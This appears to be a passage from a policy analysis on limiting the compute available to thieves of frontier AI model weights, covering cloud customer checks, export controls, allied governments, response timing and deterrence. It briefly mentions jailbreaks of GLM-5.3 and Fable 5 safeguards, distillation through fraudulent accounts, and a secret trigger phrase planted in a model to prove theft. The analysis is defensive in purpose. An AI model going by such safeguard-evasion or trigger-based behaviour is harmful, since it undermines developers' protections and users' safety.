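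Small rentals are much harder to police. Twenty-four H100s rent for about $1,700 a day, which is ordinary business for a cloud company. Suppose 10,000 customers rent that many chips and five of them are running stolen weights. A check that catches 80% of wrongdoers and wrongly flags 2% of honest customers would flag four of the five, along with about 200 innocent customers. Staff would have to investigate about 50 customers for each wrongdoer they found. The fraudulent accounts used to distill Claude suggest that real checks may do worse.

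Providers also have a financial reason not to check their customers too closely. Megaspeed was a cloud company, so the current rule would have made it responsible for checking its own customers. If a provider is dishonest, the checking is in practice left to its chip supplier, which knows even less about who uses the chips.

Checks on customers would catch more thieves if providers looked at behaviour as well as identity, though many honest companies running open-weight models would look much like thieves. Providers could also share the names of customers they have turned away, because a thief refused by one provider can otherwise try another.

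### Inspectors and informants

More inspectors would help most against large diversions. An inspector who counted Megaspeed's servers and compared the total with its imports would notice 50,000 missing chips. Twenty-four missing chips would be less than 0.02% of the 136,000 it imported, and faulty records or broken servers could easily explain them. Inspectors can also visit only a few sites. If they choose 10 data centres in 100 at random each year, a smuggler has a 90% chance of avoiding a visit that year and a 73% chance of avoiding one for three years. A severe penalty could still deter a real business, but it would hardly deter a shell company with nothing to lose.

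Paying informants could catch more smuggling for less money, because large schemes need many people. People have to order the servers, arrange transport, keep the accounts and deceive the manufacturer, and any of them might talk for a big enough reward. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that resulted from their information. A whistleblower would receive $10 million to $30 million from a $100 million fine, which is probably more than most participants earn from smuggling.

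If an informant's reward depends on a fine, the informant gets paid only if someone pays the fine. An American manufacturer would have to pay, but a bankrupt shell company could not, so Congress might need to fund some rewards separately. A small operation is also less likely to produce an informant. Only a few people might handle three servers, and if they work for an intelligence agency, they have more to fear from talking.

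### How small a leak is enough?

The table shows how much smuggled compute would still arrive if enforcement stopped part of a flow as large as 2025's. It uses Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 H100-equivalents for that flow and assumes a stolen model the size of Kimi K3.

| Share of smuggling stopped | H100-equivalents that still arrive in a year | Copies of the model | Slow agents |
|---|---|---|---|
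| None | 480,000 | 20,000 | 8.7 million |
| 90% | 48,000 | 2,000 | 870,000 |
| 99% | 4,800 | 200 | 87,000 |
| 99.9% | 480 | 20 | 8,700 |

Stopping 90% of the flow would significantly hinder the largest projects. Building a successor to the stolen model within a year could take 170,000 H100-equivalents, and the remaining chips would supply less than a third of that. But they would still be enough to give a thousand AI researchers the help that OpenAI's researchers get. If enforcement stopped 99%, the remainder would meet only the lower estimates of the compute those researchers would need. Even at 99.9%, a hacking team would have 20 times as many chips as it needs to run one copy of the model.

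Price is not much of an obstacle either. Epoch AI lists one alleged sale of about 2,000 chips for $103 million, or roughly $51,500 each. At that price, 24 chips would cost $1.2 million, about 0.3% of the lowest estimate of North Korea's annual spending on cyber operations.

China does not depend on this year's smuggling for such small uses, but a smaller state might. The 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case would nearly double the stock of a state that already had 2,000.

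## Which other governments would have to take part?

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California. A Taiwanese company makes them with Dutch and Japanese machines, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and the finished servers may end up in a data centre in Malaysia. The government of any of these countries could make it harder for someone who has stolen model weights to get chips to run them, or could decline to help.

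The governments Washington needs help from depend on what the thief wants to do with the model. For the largest uses, such as building a successor to the stolen model, the most important are those of countries that make chips, memory and chipmaking machines, because they affect how many chips China can add each year. But a thief who needs only 24 H100s to run one copy of the model could rent them in almost any country with a commercial data centre, and no realistic coalition would include all of those countries.

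### How US law reaches foreign-made chips

The US controls foreign-made chips under the foreign direct product rule. In the version for AI chips, US export law applies to a chip that meets two tests, even if it has no American parts. First, the chip must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. Second, the seller must know that the chip is going to a country or company for which BIS requires a licence.

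Almost every advanced chip meets the first test, because chip factories use American machines to etch and inspect wafers. In 2020, Washington used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TSMC complied because it could not run its factories for long without American machines and spare parts. Other large chip and memory makers depend on American suppliers in the same way.

The rule has much less force against a broker who already has the chips. BIS can blacklist the broker, and prosecutors can charge its owners and request their extradition, but American agents can't search a data centre in Malaysia or seize its servers. The local police would have to do that, under local law. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks with the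 AI chips missing. Singapore's own investigation of Megaspeed concerns possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, and a reseller who hadn't lied to anyone might have broken only American law.

### The countries that make chips, memory and machines

In June 2025, Taiwan began requiring its companies to get permission before exporting to Huawei or SMIC. But such a blacklist works only if the supplier recognises the customer, and Huawei had already bought from TSMC through a front company.

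South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The main legal barrier to their selling it to China is a December 2024 US rule that relies on the foreign direct product rule. Their cooperation matters more as Huawei uses up its stockpile of foreign memory. Both companies have large memory factories in China, so Beijing can also put pressure on them.

The Netherlands and Japan have their own licensing systems for chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. It has never shipped one to China. The Dutch government has also limited exports of some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines since 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. When the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign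 machines in December 2024, it exempted both countries.

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, could end that arrangement. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, the bill would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. These machines need regular maintenance and parts, so the servicing ban could have a large effect by reducing what Chinese factories produce with machines they already own. A sales ban only limits how many more they can buy.

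The Dutch government strongly objects to the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, down from nearly a third last year. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that relays Reuters and Bloomberg, says Sjoerdsma is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and may consider countermeasures with the EU.

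The Netherlands already restricts some DUV lithography machines, so the dispute is about which government decides how strict the controls should be. A US law that forced the Dutch to go further might close gaps in those controls, but it could make them less willing to help the next time Washington asks for something it cannot compel, such as intelligence about a theft of model weights.

### The countries that host data centres

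The AI Diffusion Rule tried to manage host countries by sorting the world into three groups. About 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while countries such as China and Russia could buy almost none. Most others, including Singapore, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the 27 EU members, each faced a limit of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The European Commission objected that the rule treated EU members unequally. When the US Commerce Department dropped the rule, it acknowledged that treating dozens of countries as second-tier would have damaged relations with them. The limit would also have done little about small thefts, because 50,000 H100s could run about 2,000 copies of a stolen model.

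The November 2026 rule adds licence requirements for only five countries, but its limit on renting to Chinese customers applies everywhere. The first reactions in Southeast Asia were cautious. Thailand's vice minister for commerce told CNBC that the country did not want to be a hub for sending chips to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and consulting industry. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Within days, Singapore and the United States agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*).

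Malaysia's position is less clear. Since July 2025 it has required exporters to give 30 days' notice before sending American AI chips abroad, but this doesn't cover chips that stay in Malaysia and are rented to foreign customers. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, says operators should follow the November rule. He also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it arrived, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the ministry arranged for operators to be told not to serve any of the seven.

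Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has set limits on this cooperation. In late November he said Malaysia would respect conditions that Washington placed on American companies but would keep working with Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026). On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would not accept similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere, The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. Anwar was mainly discussing companies that make chips in Malaysia, so it isn't clear whether he would also resist limits on renting. If Malaysia helped enforce the rule only against American-owned data centres, it would leave out the Malaysian- and Chinese-owned ones that worry BIS more.

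Anwar has economic reasons for caution. According to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. American investors contributed about RM60 billion across all industries and Chinese investors about RM38 billion, so Malaysia can't easily offend either country. One industry source told Mustaffa that up to half of the future data-centre capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of Malaysian jobs could be at stake.

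The Bureau of Industry and Security also says the Commerce Department will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the November rule and may penalise them. The department may restrict imports from those countries, require more licences for chips or lower their status in the export control system. It may also blacklist the people and companies involved, or temporarily ban exports to them. The threat gives a government a reason to act even when nobody has broken local law. But tariffs on Malaysian goods would also hurt the American companies that have invested in Malaysia.

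Such penalties would be hard to justify over a small rental, because a government could easily fail to notice one without knowingly allowing it. Malaysia's data centres, including those still being built, have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts. The three servers needed to run one copy of a stolen model draw about 34 kilowatts, roughly a 700,000th as much.

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to G42, an Emirati AI company, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Those chips could hold more than 4,000 copies of a stolen model. The United States has leverage over G42 because the company wants more chips in later years, but US officials still rely on G42 and the Emirati government to report what happens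 inside the data centres.

| Government | Role | Existing controls | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Makes most advanced AI chips | Its own licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC, plus US law | Orders through front companies |
| South Korea | Makes most high-bandwidth memory | Mainly US law | Smuggled memory |
| Netherlands | Makes lithography machines | Its own licences | Some older machines, and servicing |
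| Japan | Makes other chipmaking machines | Its own licences | Equipment outside its list |
| Singapore | Trades servers and hosts cloud companies | Its own laws against false declarations, plus US law | Resale or rental that involves no false declaration |
| Malaysia | Hosts data centres | Its own notice requirement for chip exports, plus US law | Rentals, especially from companies that are not American |
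| United Arab Emirates | Hosts data centres | US licences with security conditions | Checks on what customers run |

### Would a proven theft bring other governments together?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than 30 countries adopted export controls similar to the American ones. But when the United States, Britain, the EU and others jointly criticised China in July 2021 over the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email software, they imposed no sanctions. Theft of model weights would look more like the Exchange hack, because most governments would learn of it from an American company or intelligence agency, whereas everyone could see the invasion.

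Allies would probably want evidence that someone had copied the weights, such as the developer's network records. They would probably also want evidence of who did it, which American agencies might be reluctant to share because it could reveal their sources. Allies would also want to rule out distillation, since a Chinese model that resembles Claude might have been trained on Claude's answers instead of built from its weights.

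If the developer had trained the model to respond to a secret trigger phrase, the phrase could help distinguish theft from distillation, because the ordinary answers used for distillation would probably never have contained it. An allied government could type the phrase and see the result for itself. But the test requires access to the suspect model, and an intelligence agency running that model wouldn't offer it to the public.

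Allies would have more reason to act, and to risk their trade with China, if the stolen model threatened them too than if the main damage was lost revenue for OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain, for example, could ask AISI how dangerous a stolen hacking model was.

A host country would need more specific evidence, such as the name of the data centre and the customer. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the Supermicro case. If the United States wanted Singaporean police to seize servers within days of a theft, it would have to share information much more freely.

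Host governments might still hesitate. A search that found nothing could frighten other customers, and cutting off a large Chinese client over a secret American accusation could cost far more than the servers earned. Washington could offset some of these losses by promising more chips or faster licences in return for inspections. Anwar seems open to a bargain, at least with foreign investors. He said those who want the government's help to protect supply chains should pay for it.

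Other governments would be less likely to resist tighter controls if North Korea stole the weights. UN sanctions adopted in 2017 already prohibit every member state from exporting machinery and electrical equipment to the country, and few governments need its trade. The difficulty would be getting China and Russia to enforce the ban, although both voted for it. Russia has since vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored compliance.

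### What China can do in return

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and other components. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. In October China announced wider controls that, for the first time, covered foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, in effect creating its own version of the foreign direct product rule.

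China's October rare-earth controls helped change American policy. In the truce that followed, China suspended the controls and the United States suspended its plan to extend its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports, and BIS has postponed the affiliates rule to the same date. The April licences remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

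The threat of retaliation did not stop the Commerce Department from announcing the November rule three days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. But a week later, Beijing extended a separate pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) says China is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, and that Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. Retaliation may therefore affect how many licences BIS grants more than whether the rule survives.

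American allies are more exposed to Chinese retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and within two months the Dutch government suspended its order. Allied governments may therefore want a promise of help with shortages before they join new controls. If allies tightened controls after a theft, China could cut off a mineral immediately, and they might never be able to measure how much the controls had limited the thief.

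### Are chips the wrong place to apply pressure?

The London think tank Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that Washington relies too heavily on chips. It gives three reasons. Smugglers and middlemen get around the controls. Developers can improve models with better algorithms instead of more chips, as DeepSeek has shown. And countries benefit from AI by using it widely, which often takes only small models. Chatham House also complains that American policy changes too often for allies to plan around.

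Chatham House would keep export controls but add other measures. Governments could limit the compute available for training powerful models, restrict who can query models and at what scale, and check who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Getting around all three would be harder than getting around one. The think tank adds that allies need shared rules for these measures, because people exploit gaps between countries' systems.

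This argument is about slowing a rival's AI development and applies only partly to stolen weights. The thief already has the finished model, so limits on training matter only if the thief wants to build on it. Restrictions on queries would protect the developer's service, but a thief who runs a private copy never uses it. Of the three layers, only the checks on cloud customers would affect someone who just wants to run the model, and those checks depend on the same host countries as the November rule. Better algorithms do weaken chip controls against a thief when they reduce the computing needed for each answer.

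Supporters of tighter coordination see the leaks as a reason to close the gaps. BIS describes its rule on rented computing as a logical extension of its limits on buying chips, and the MATCH Act's sponsors want something similar for chipmaking machines. Supporters can point to EUV machines, a key technology that a handful of suppliers and a willing Dutch government have kept out of China, and to Huawei's small share of world chip production.

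The two sides agree that controls work better when allies share them, but disagree more about what to control and how hard to push. For large uses of a stolen model, the supporters of coordination have the better case, because only a few countries can supply chips or machines on that scale. Washington could still lose help it needs elsewhere if it forces those countries to comply. For uses that need a few dozen chips, Chatham House is right that a determined buyer will find a way around any single control, and adding more governments would do little to change that.

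## Would tightening controls after a theft act in time?

A government that learned of a theft could cut off rented computing, stop chip sales or restrict chipmaking machines. Only cutting off rented computing is likely to have much effect while the stolen model is still better than the models anyone can download. That lead has recently lasted between two and seven months after a model's release, though it may last longer if the developer keeps the model private.

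### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Stolen weights keep working indefinitely, but they lose most of their advantage once an equally good open-weight model comes out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long this takes by finding, for each major open-weight release, when a publicly available closed model had first scored as well on a combined index of tests. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, but Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175.

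The gap between open-weight and closed models widens again after each release. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken K3.1 Pro, and closed models had reached its score 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368 on the index and K3.1 Pro scored 337, so a thief who had just stolen Claude Fable 5.2 would still have a stronger model than the best open-weight one.

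Other measurements of general ability give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI compares the 2026 gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a gap of six months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

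For hacking, open-weight models are estimated to be four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated network attacks, where a model has to follow a long plan. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

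Tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that a model trained on another model's outputs may do well on particular tests but less well in general.

A stolen hacking model is probably most dangerous in the first weeks after the theft. AISI describes the gap before attackers have similar models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws. A thief who gets the model at the start of that period can attack software that nobody has repaired yet. A control that takes effect five months later would come after the most dangerous weeks.

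### Models the developer has not released

These gaps are measured from the day a closed model becomes public. If a thief steals a model three months before its release, and an open-weight model matches it six months after release, the thief has a nine-month lead.

A secret model may also be harder to catch up with. Rivals can't train on its outputs, and they may not know that anyone has built it. Epoch AI compares AI breakthroughs to the four-minute mile, because companies put more effort into something once a competitor has shown it is possible. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

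Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gives a partial test of this. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but let only selected defenders use it, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Anthropic's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Restricting access to Mythos therefore doesn't seem to have gained much extra time. But Mythos was publicly known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in hacking ability the same month, was on general sale. A model that nobody outside the company had heard of might keep its lead for longer, perhaps a year, though there is no good evidence on this.

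The Chinese government could also unintentionally keep stolen weights valuable for longer. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. If the best Chinese models stopped being free to download, a criminal group or a small state would have to wait longer for a free equivalent of a stolen model.

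### How quickly each control takes effect

A cloud company can disable a customer's account in minutes. Governments need longer to require this, but not necessarily very long. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS filed the November 2026 rule on 16 November, put it into force three days later and is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers got 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule takes about three months to have its full effect.

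A ban on chip sales is slower because it leaves the thief with every chip already installed. Data centres also have chips in storage and on order, and need months to get new ones running. The November rule lets some shipments already on their way arrive within 30 days. A sales ban would probably take six months to a year to noticeably affect the amount of computing available.

Controls on chipmaking machines take several years to have much effect. A factory that can't buy new machines can still use its old ones, so the controls mainly prevent it from expanding. Expansion is slow anyway. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and needed more than four years to start volume production there. Refusing to service existing machines would work faster, but the MATCH Act would first give allies 150 days to agree.

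| Control | Time until it noticeably reduces computing | Useful against a model with six months of value left? |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off rented computing | Days to three months | Yes, if the thief rents |
| Stopping chip sales | Six months to a year | Barely |
| Refusing to service chipmaking machines | Probably a year or more | No |
| Stopping sales of chipmaking machines | Several years | No |

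These delays begin only when somebody notices the theft. Suppose a stolen model stays useful for nine months. The developer discovers the intrusion after three months, and the government takes another two to identify the thief and agree on a response. That leaves four months, which is enough time to cut off rented computing but not enough for a ban on chip sales to have much effect. If the developer takes a year to discover the theft, as can easily happen with a skilled intruder, tightening controls will come too late.

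### How much computing a late ban removes

Suppose a country has 100 units of computing and adds 50 a year. Six months after a theft, it would normally have 125. If other governments immediately halt half of the new supply, it receives 12.5 units instead of 25 and ends up with 112.5, a cut of 10%. In general,

cut = (share of supply halted × expected new supply) ÷ (starting stock + expected new supply).

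The cut reduces the total work the thief can do by even less, because it starts at zero and grows over the six months. The country averages 106.25 units over that period instead of 112.5, so it loses under 6% of its computing time.

A cut becomes large if the stock is growing fast, the ban stops most of the new supply, or the ban lasts for years. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. The table compares a stock growing that fast with one that gains a steady 50 units a year.

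| Growth without the ban | Share of new supply halted | Cut after six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units a year | Half | 10% | 17% | 25% |
| 50 units a year | All | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 2.5-fold a year | Half | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| 2.5-fold a year | All | 37% | 60% | 84% |

China is closer to the first two rows. Its domestic stock probably grew by about half in 2026, but much of that growth came from Huawei. A ban on Nvidia sales would not reduce Huawei's output, so halting even half of China's new supply would be ambitious. A six-month ban that cut China's computing by 10% would slow a very large project slightly and leave plenty of chips for everything else.

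Controls reduce the stock much more if they start well before the theft. Suppose that without controls the stock would grow to 200 units by the time of the theft and 225 six months later. If governments had begun halting half of the new supply two years before the theft, the stock six months after it would be 162.5 units, a cut of 28%. If they began on the day of the theft, it would be 212.5 units, a cut of under 6%.

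A ban after the theft could do more against a thief who has few chips and wants many. If a small state has 100 chips and tries to buy another 900 to run a stolen model, a complete ban would leave it with a tenth of what it wanted. But those 100 chips could still run four copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

Cutting off rented computing is different because it takes away capacity the customer is already using. If 30 of a country's 100 units of computing were in foreign data centres, roughly the share analysts estimate for Chinese companies, the country could lose them in a few weeks. A state that ran the stolen model at home would mainly face a shortage of chips for commercial work.

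Controls on chips and chipmaking machines therefore need to be in place well before a theft, preferably years before. A government can wait until after a theft to cut off rentals of computing power, but only if it already has the legal power to do so and knows which companies to call.

### The June 2026 order

The US government has shown it can act within hours against a company under its jurisdiction. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order to keep Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the models' release, and didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic began removing access the same day, even though it thought the government was mistaken. By the following day both models were off for every customer and a US official had confirmed the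 order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government can also act by request, as when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

This worked because Anthropic controlled the servers, had managers the government could hold responsible, and wanted to stay in business. A foreign intelligence service running stolen weights on its own machines has no reason to obey a letter from the Commerce Department. The government might know where the machines are and still be unable to turn them off.

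If the thief rented chips from an American cloud company, the government could send that company a similar order, and the company would probably comply just as quickly. A foreign data centre that depended on Nvidia might comply too, for fear of losing future deliveries, but it would be more likely to ask for evidence and consult its own government first.

The June order was also very imprecise. It was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it also cut off Americans, including some who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer networks. The concern turned out to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many models weaker than Fable 5, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had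 trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

An emergency order to cloud companies could have the same problem. Companies ordered to stop serving anyone who might be running a stolen model would either cut off many honest customers or interpret the order so narrowly that it did little. The government might struggle to keep such an order in force for the six months that the stolen model stayed valuable.

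### Looking for the stolen model

Asking cloud companies to look for the stolen weights would be more precise. Even a provider that can't read a customer's files can see how many chips the customer rents, how heavily it uses them and how much data moves between them. From this, the provider may be able to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one, and guess the model's size. But a stolen model the size of Kimi K3 would look much like Kimi K3 in this data, and customers can run Kimi K3 legally.

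The developer could give providers a hash of the stolen files, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. Providers could check for it automatically without learning anything about the model. But changing a single weight would defeat the check, so a thief who converted the weights from 16 bits to four would evade it even if they only meant to save memory.

Comparing some of the weights themselves would be more reliable. Light fine-tuning hardly changes most weights, and conversion to four bits only rounds them, so a few thousand weights from known places in the model would still match closely. The developer could safely share that many, because they would be useless without the other trillions. A thief could reorder the model's experts without changing its answers, but a better test could use statistics that don't depend on their order.

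Any such test needs access to the weights. A provider that runs models for customers can scan the files they upload. A provider that rents out whole servers would need permission to look inside them, and Nvidia's H100 and newer chips can keep data encrypted so that even the server's owner can't read it. Providers could require a scan before renting out a large number of chips, but a thief could then choose a provider that didn't.

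Cutting off a suspected thief may achieve little if other providers don't act too. The files for Kimi K3 take up 1,561 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second,

1,561 × 8 ÷ 10 ≈ 1,250 seconds.

The thief could upload the model to a new provider in about 21 minutes, or three and a half hours if the connection were a tenth as fast. Opening an account and finding available chips might take longer than the upload, unless the thief had prepared several accounts in advance. A provider would therefore have to warn the others almost immediately.

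Cutting off a thief's compute also alerts them that they have been found. Investigators might prefer to watch the account for a few days to learn who controls it and whether there are other copies. Waiting would make sense if the thief were running a small business on the model, but not if they were about to attack a power grid.

Searches like these would be most useful against criminals and small states, which are more likely to rent compute. They might also reveal a theft that had gone unnoticed, which could save more time than a faster response.

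### Could a threat deter the theft?

The United States could announce in advance that it will automatically tighten export controls on any country that steals frontier model weights. The threat would be meant to deter theft, so it wouldn't matter that the controls took years to have their full effect. A government that cares about its AI industry in 2030 might not risk that industry for a model that would be useful for only six months.

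Whether the threat works depends on how likely the thief thinks the punishment is. Suppose a state sees a 30% chance that the United States will prove who stole the weights and a 50% chance that it will then carry out its threat. The expected penalty is only

0.3 × 0.5 = 15%

of the full penalty, so the full penalty would have to cost the state nearly seven times what the theft was worth. Better detection would therefore strengthen the threat as well as speed up the response.

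People disagree about how much tighter controls would hurt China. An article in Lawfare argues that three years of restrictions didn't create a lasting gap between American and Chinese AI, and that the gap narrowed. Epoch AI guesses it has stayed about the same, but quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying it may be widening. The complaints from Tencent and Alibaba after the November rule suggest that losing rented computing hurts quite a lot. A threat to stop selling H200s would be much weaker, since Beijing itself has been keeping them out.

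A threat to tighten controls after a theft is also weaker if the United States has already imposed most of the controls available. Imposing them all beforehand limits what a thief can do, though, and holding some back leaves potential thieves with more chips. Controls on rented computing are the best candidate to hold back, because the United States can allow rentals in normal times and cut them off quickly.

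China would also have to believe that the controls would stay as they are if it stole nothing, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Morrison Foerster describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter American controls since October 2022, with some interruptions. In July 2026 Uren thought the Trump administration was almost certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies to protect American investment in frontier models. If China expects more restrictions whatever it does, the threat of tighter controls gives it little reason to hold back, and it might even prefer to steal a model before security improves.

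Writing the penalty into law would make it more believable but not fully automatic, because someone would still have to decide that a theft had happened and who was responsible. Officials who feared retaliation could put off that decision, as Washington put off its wider blacklist after China restricted rare earths. But the November rule suggests that Washington doesn't always avoid confrontation.

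Congress could set a deadline for the decision and give it to a panel outside the Commerce Department. It could also choose a moderate penalty, such as ending all large compute rentals to Chinese companies for a year. China would be more likely to believe this threat than the threat of a complete technology embargo, because Washington could more easily withstand the retaliation.

North Korea is already under such heavy sanctions that the threat of losing access to chips would hardly affect it, and a criminal gang has no national industry to protect. Threatening the companies that rent chips to such thieves would make more sense, because those companies have a business to lose.
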